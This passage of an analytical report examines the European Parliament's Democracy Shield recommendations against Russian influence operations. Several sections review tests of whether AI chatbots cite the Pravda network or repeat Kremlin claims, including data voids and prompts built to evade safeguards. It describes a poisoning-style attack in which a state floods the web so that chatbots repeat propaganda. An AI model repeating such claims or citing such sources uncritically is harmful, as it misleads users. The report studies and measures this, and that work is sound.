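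The result is concerning, but it doesn't show that a third of the answers came from the Pravda network. The network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from RT or an influencer. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles, and those links are evidence that the chatbots found the articles through live search, rather than that the network had altered their training. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but the chatbots in its test cited 92 of them.

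There is also reason to doubt that the volume of articles mattered. In July 2024 NewsGuard had tested chatbots on stories created by Dougan and got almost the same result, 32%, with the chatbots citing his fake local news sites and YouTube videos. The two tests used different claims, so they aren't directly comparable, but Dougan evidently didn't need millions of articles to get his stories into the chatbots' answers.

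### A second test, with a much lower result

On 22 April 2025, the day Jankowicz testified in Brussels, Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. The Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published the results in October, too late for Tobé's working document.

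Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, ten presented the Pravda material as one of several "conflicting reports", and only one warned that the site was known for disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues blame chatbots' links to Pravda sites on data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If a Pravda site is the only one with a story about a secret laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot searching for that laboratory will find the Pravda site. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only for narrow ones.

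The explanation is sensible, but the test for it is weak. Only five of the 13 questions produced any Pravda links, and if those five had been scattered at random, all three of the broad questions would have produced none about one time in five. The two explanations are also compatible, as Lawfare notes when it treats accidental and deliberate contamination as separate causes of AI failures. Somebody flooding the web would presumably succeed first where there was least competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites copy everything, including stories that Western media cover heavily, which doesn't look like a strategy aimed at gaps. That is a reasonable point about the operators' intent, but they could still benefit from the gaps by accident.

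Critics object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure questions designed to evade safeguards, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it. These objections are mostly fair. On the last one, NewsGuard did count outright debunking separately, but it scored an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a caution attached.

### How the questions change the percentage

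The study's appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of Pravda links for each question. Each question had 32 answers, so we can recalculate the headline figure for any subset of the questions.

| Questions included | Answers linking to Pravda | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 0 of 96 | 0% |
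| The 5 taken from NewsGuard | 14 of 160 | 8.75% |
| The 5 modelled on obscure Pravda stories | 20 of 160 | 12.5% |
| All 13 | 34 of 416 | 8.2% |
| Only the 5 that produced any links | 34 of 160 | 21.25% |

The chatbots and the answers are the same in every row. A researcher could honestly report anything from 0% to 21% by choosing different questions. The choice of chatbot also matters, since Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links.

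Suppose someone asks 1,000 questions about the war, of which 990 are broad and ten are obscure. At these rates, we'd expect about one answer with a Pravda link (10 × 12.5% = 1.25), or roughly 0.1%. This assumes that broad questions never produce such a link, which 96 answers are too few to establish. Still, the example shows why neither 33% nor 8% measures how often ordinary users meet this material. To estimate that, researchers would need to know what people ask, and the AI companies hold that data.

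### Newer tests

Later tests suggest that the Pravda network is a small part of a larger problem. In *Talking points*, a study for the London-based research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 answers about the war from four chatbots in five languages. Eighteen per cent cited Russian state media or other sources tied to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for prompts that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. Only two links came from the Pravda network. He concluded that outsiders have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

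In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of five AI models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of answers rejected the claims in some way and 16.6% treated them as legitimate or endorsed them. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. The claims were also so strange that few reliable outlets would have written about them, so the test almost entirely measured how models handle data voids, or topics with little reliable coverage.

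The most encouraging result comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test in which NewsGuard took part. Researchers put 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's test of March 2025. Chatbots have probably improved, but some of the difference comes from the questions, because this time nobody used prompts designed to produce misinformation. NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which the earlier tests had not done. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

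These tests could still miss a good deal of propaganda, because counting links to known Russian sites does not detect it elsewhere. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian narratives, since many were on mainstream sites. A chatbot that never cites a Pravda site can therefore still repeat the same narratives from mainstream sources.

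## What countermeasures did the committee propose, and would they work?

The committee wants a stronger EU centre against foreign manipulation, wider sanctions, stricter enforcement against online platforms and checks on political donors. These measures could make Russia's campaigns slower and more expensive. They probably wouldn't stop the contractors behind Doppelganger, who have carried on through three years of EU sanctions, and they barely address chatbots that cite the Pravda network.

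### How the report took shape

Tomas Tobé's working document of April 2025 already proposed a European centre. It mentioned the Pravda network but not Moldova or Doppelganger, although witnesses had told the committee about Doppelganger a week earlier.

Tobé's draft report is dated 18 December 2025, five weeks after the Commission published its plan. In it, he called for deeper reforms of the plan and stronger enforcement of existing digital rules, according to MLex's *Deeper reforms needed to safeguard EU democracy, draft report says* (2026). Agence Europe reported that he found the Commission's proposal "still too limited". Members were due to discuss their 1,655 amendments on 17 March 2026.

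The text changed a good deal after that. *The European Parliament's Democracy Shield Report*, by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), compares the draft with the committee's final version. EPD lobbied for some of the changes, so it has an interest in presenting them as improvements. EPD reports that the draft covered candidate countries inconsistently, while the final version covers them throughout. The committee also decided that a legal act should establish the centre as an autonomous EU body, so that it would outlast the present Commission.

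The committee adopted the report on 23 June 2026 by 20 votes to 9, with two abstentions. The centre-right, centre-left, liberal and Green groups supported it, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs do not want EU anti-disinformation body to be purely 'symbolic'*. The full Parliament adopted it on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to RTP's *Escudo Europeu da Democracia* (2026). Of the members who took part, 63% voted in favour, compared with 68% when Parliament set up the committee.

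Parliament's press service, in an account of the adopted report relayed in BlackSeaNews' *Європарламент схвалив практичні рекомендації для ЄС з протидії зловмисному впливу РФ*, named Russia as the main threat and listed Belarus, China, Iran and North Korea as other sources of hybrid attacks. It didn't name any of the campaigns that witnesses had described.

### What exists already

The Commission's plan relies more on enforcing existing rules and issuing guidance than on new law, and parts of it are voluntary, as political scientist Edoardo Bressanelli told the committee in a December 2025 briefing, *European Democracy Shield*. Parliament's report would go further in several areas, though not all.

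| Measure | What exists already | What Parliament's version would need |
|---|---|---|
| A resilience centre with a mandate, a budget and compulsory participation | A centre that member states join voluntarily, at work since February 2026 | New EU law |
| Wider sanctions | A sanctions regime created in October 2024 | A unanimous decision by member governments |
| Stronger DSA enforcement | The law itself, including the power to fine platforms | Commission decisions |
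| Action on malicious deepfakes | Labelling duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI | Enforcement, or new law for anything stricter |
| AI literacy | Work on citizens' resilience in the Commission's plan | Money and national education policy |
| Election systems as critical infrastructure | EU rules protecting sectors such as energy and transport | Probably an amendment to those rules |
| Identity checks on cryptocurrency donors | National laws on party funding | New law, much of it national |
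| Support for candidate countries | A role in the Commission's plan and its centre | Money from the EU budget |

### Sanctions

Parliament's earlier calls for sanctions have had some success. In April 2024 it voted 429 to 27 to repeat its call for a sanctions regime against disinformation, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament once again calls for sanctions against perpetrators of disinformation*, and member governments created one less than six months later. In May 2025 they broadened it so that they could suspend Kremlin-controlled broadcasters, according to an overview by Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026).

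Parliament now wants sanctions on people who help spread disinformation or help others evade existing sanctions. The committee's version also covered Chinese entities, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan*.

Sanctioning the Social Design Agency a second time would achieve little. EU sanctions freeze a company's assets in the EU and forbid anyone there to pay or supply it, but the agency's most important client, the Kremlin, can still pay it. The July 2023 sanctions should at least have cut the agency off from European advertising, yet CheckFirst found that Meta kept running the campaign's advertisements. Nobody enforced the rules, and adding more names to the sanctions list would not fix that.

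Sanctions on helpers are more promising. Doppelganger's operators need domains, servers and redirect links, and they buy some of these from companies within reach of Western governments. If those companies risked losing their bank accounts, they would have a reason to check their customers. The operators could still move to another supplier, but each move would take time and money. The main obstacle is that a single EU government can block a new sanctions listing.

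### The resilience centre

The European Centre for Democratic Resilience started work on 24 February 2026, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026). It is supposed to pool information from governments and EU institutions, spot threats earlier, develop warning systems and coordinate responses. Parliament wants to combine the EU's existing efforts in the centre, require every member state to take part, and give Parliament oversight.

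The Doppelganger operation shows why coordination could help. The EU first imposed sanctions over it eleven months after journalists uncovered parts of the network. The same operators targeted readers in several countries, so each national authority saw only part of the operation. A centre that shared new domains and account names the day they were found could make the operators' throwaway links useless sooner.

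Compulsory participation would close some gaps, but under the EU treaties national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Even if a law made governments send officials to the centre's meetings, it couldn't easily make their intelligence services share what they know.

Nathalie Loiseau, the committee's chair, doesn't want the centre to be purely symbolic. An opinion article in The Brussels Times' *Fight for democratic resilience* similarly warns of a "talk-shop trap". A budget would help, and the committee suggested that organisations whose activities damage public debate could fund part of it, on the polluter-pays principle. The amount raised would depend heavily on how the charge was calculated. If Meta had to pay only what it earned from Doppelganger's advertisements after the 2023 sanctions, the centre would get $338,000, enough for a few salaries.

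The centre would also have to decide when to publicise its findings. If Thomas Rid is right that the Social Design Agency uses Western exposure to impress its client, an official EU warning about every cloned website would help the agency's business. Quietly passing the sites' addresses to platforms and domain registrars might do the agency more damage.

### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

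Tobé argues that the EU has not yet fully implemented the DSA, and in June 2026 he supported fines for X, according to Brussels Signal (2026). When the Commission presented its plan in November 2025, Euronews reported that the Commission had not yet penalised any platform, under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The following month the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Investigators need advertising archives and platform data to find operations like Doppelganger, although the case was not about Russia.

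Fines are less useful against individual posts. X refused to remove some of the Polish posts that Alliance4Europe reported, saying the DSA did not require it to. X may have been right about each post individually, because linking to a genuine newspaper article is legal. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that X fails to deal with coordinated fake accounts in general, which would be a systemic risk. In Free Press Unlimited's *We call for a European Centre for Democratic Resilience*, press freedom groups say they want the new centre to be connected to this part of the law. That seems sensible, because the centre could collect evidence of a pattern, which a single complaint lacks.

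The committee also wants platforms to publish, at least once a year, what they pay the people who post on them. Victoire Rio had criticised the lack of oversight of these payments. Disclosure would help show whether platforms are paying propagandists. It would not reveal payments to the Moldovans whom Ilan Shor's network recruited, because the organisers were to pay them directly.

### Deepfakes, AI literacy and chatbots

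The AI Act requires companies that build AI generators to mark their output in a way that software can detect, and it requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is one. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for both duties. A later date would make little difference to covert operations, because a Storm-1516 operator who fakes a news report won't label it.

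The Act covers users outside the EU if people inside it see the results, but no European regulator can collect a fine from a pseudonymous contractor in Moscow. The marking duty has a better chance of working, because a careless operator might use a commercial generator and leave the hidden mark in place. But a more careful operator can download an open model and switch the marking off, or edit a real video with ordinary software. Platforms would also have to look for the marks and act on them.

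AI literacy is a reasonable long-term aim, but it places a heavy burden on users. In the Manchester and Bern test, chatbots almost never warned users about the Pravda sites they linked to, so even a well-taught user would have had to recognise the sites by their addresses.

Tobé warned early about the Pravda network, but neither BlackSeaNews nor EPD mentions a measure aimed at the sources chatbots cite. EPD refers to AI search only once in its overview, when discussing the traffic that independent media lose to it.

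The broader measures involving the DSA and sanctions could help indirectly. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a chatbot that searches the web does much the same job as a search engine. The Commission could use those duties to ask a chatbot company how it ranks its sources. The Demos test of claims from a sanctioned Russian front group showed that sanctions alone don't keep an outlet out of chatbots' answers.

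The other measure is funding for media and fact-checkers. The Commission announced €5 million for a European network of fact-checkers in May 2025. If chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because nobody else has written about a story, as Alyukov and colleagues argue, a published debunking gives them a better source to cite. Such funding may be the most useful thing the EU does about chatbots, although it wasn't designed for that. It would work only for stories that fact-checkers notice, and usually only after the first users have asked about them.

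### Moldova and political money

Parliament wants a "know your donor" rule for political donations in cryptocurrency, modelled on the identity checks banks carry out on customers. The rule would make it harder for a foreign sponsor to donate to a party from an anonymous digital wallet. But it wouldn't cover payments to voters, which Moldova's police accused Shor's network of making, and a party colluding with a foreign sponsor won't report its own donor. The rule would still be useful because it would give prosecutors a clear offence to charge. Evghenia Gutul, for example, went to prison over illegal party funding rather than propaganda.

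Treating election systems as critical infrastructure should make it harder to hack a voter register or take down an electoral authority's website, but it does not address cloned newspapers, invented scandals or bribes.

Support for candidate countries fits the Moldovan case best. Moldovan police and courts pursued the money themselves, and an undercover BBC reporter exposed the paid posting network. More money for investigators, election authorities and independent media would strengthen the kind of work that produced these results. According to *Democracy Shield wird zum Zensurschild* (2026), a press release in which Austria's far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) criticises the decision, Parliament voted to let EU money support media outside the Union and replace funding that the United States has withdrawn. The committee also objected that the Commission's proposal for the next long-term budget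 drops the separate programmes for human rights, democracy and civil society abroad. Parliament has real leverage here because the budget needs its consent.

None of these measures would stop paid sabotage, which the hearings had also covered. According to Magenta (2026), the committee's text raises the possibility of giving Europol, the EU's police agency, a mandate on hybrid threats and sabotage. Police cooperation is a more natural way than platform regulation to deal with someone who recruits vandals through Telegram.

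### "Censorship shield"

The FPÖ voted against the report and calls the Shield a *Zensurschild* ("censorship shield"). Petra Steger, an FPÖ member of the European Parliament, says Brussels is using the fight against disinformation as a pretext to build an ever denser system for monitoring, rating and influencing political debate. She asks who will decide which criticism is legitimate and which sources are trustworthy, and who will oversee the people in control.

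Tobé replied in the plenary debate that the report doesn't regulate political opinions. He said that Russian bots, foreign interference and election manipulation are not free speech. The committee also argues in its text that freedom of expression belongs to humans, not to machines or software.

This approach works well against Doppelganger's cloned sites and fake accounts, but less well against real people who speak for themselves. EPD reports that the committee wants influencers to follow a framework similar to journalistic standards. A European influencer with unpopular opinions could reasonably ask who would enforce those standards, and Tobé didn't help his case in June when, according to Brussels Signal, he warned that "if you don't stop this, you are working for Russia". EPD also reports that the committee considers the fight against foreign manipulation hopeless unless the EU addresses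 domestic causes of disinformation as well.

Newspaper publishers share part of the concern. News Media Europe's *Statement on the establishment of the European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026) supports the centre's aims but asks for safeguards to keep public authorities from judging whether journalism is true. The EU's definition of foreign information manipulation and interference should help, since the centre can identify a fake account without ruling on what it posted. But the FPÖ says the report also calls on platforms to give more prominence to independent and verified sources. If so, Steger's question deserves an answer, because somebody has to decide which sources qualify.

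Steger also complains that Parliament rejected a broad transparency duty for the funding of NGOs and think tanks. According to EPD, however, the committee replaced wording that singled out civil society with a call for transparent funding of interest representation in general. That is fairer to NGOs, but it doesn't create the binding duty the FPÖ wanted.

### Sovereignty, and whether the plan is too weak

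The conservative ECR group accepts much of the committee's diagnosis. The group's *Democracy must be protected but not centralised in Brussels* supports bold action against Russia's hybrid operations but warns against using the Shield as a pretext for moving powers from member states to the EU. This disagreement over powers includes whether participation in the centre should be compulsory. Supporters think any government that stays out leaves a gap in Europe's defences, but the ECR objects that compulsion would take away governments' right to choose.

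Elections are the most sensitive part of the proposals. The FPÖ says Parliament rejected an amendment that would have clearly limited EU influence on national votes. According to Mediafax, supporters of the report cited Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election in its favour. Romania's own constitutional court annulled that election, and none of the centre's described tasks would let the centre annul one. While the plan was still only a proposal, MCC Brussels nevertheless called the Shield a fortress protecting the "unelected European Commission from domestic dissent".

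Other critics think the Commission has done too little. In an EPP Group statement, Tobé called its plan a welcome step that "does not yet match the scale and urgency of the threats". Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, called it only a first step, according to the European Partnership for Democracy. In a policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre, Quaritsch (2025) points out that the plan builds on Commission packages from 2020 and 2023 that also focused on external threats online.

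The complaints that the proposals are too weak and that they overreach can both be true, because EU law mostly binds people and companies inside the EU. Platforms, parties, influencers and national governments would carry most of the new duties, while the contractors in Moscow would be affected only indirectly. This is a good reason to favour measures that cut off an operation's money, servers and accounts.

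The Commission usually has three months to answer Parliament's requests, so its answer is due around 15 December 2026. If it proposes a law on the centre, member governments will also have to agree to it, which means deciding whether to make their own participation compulsory.
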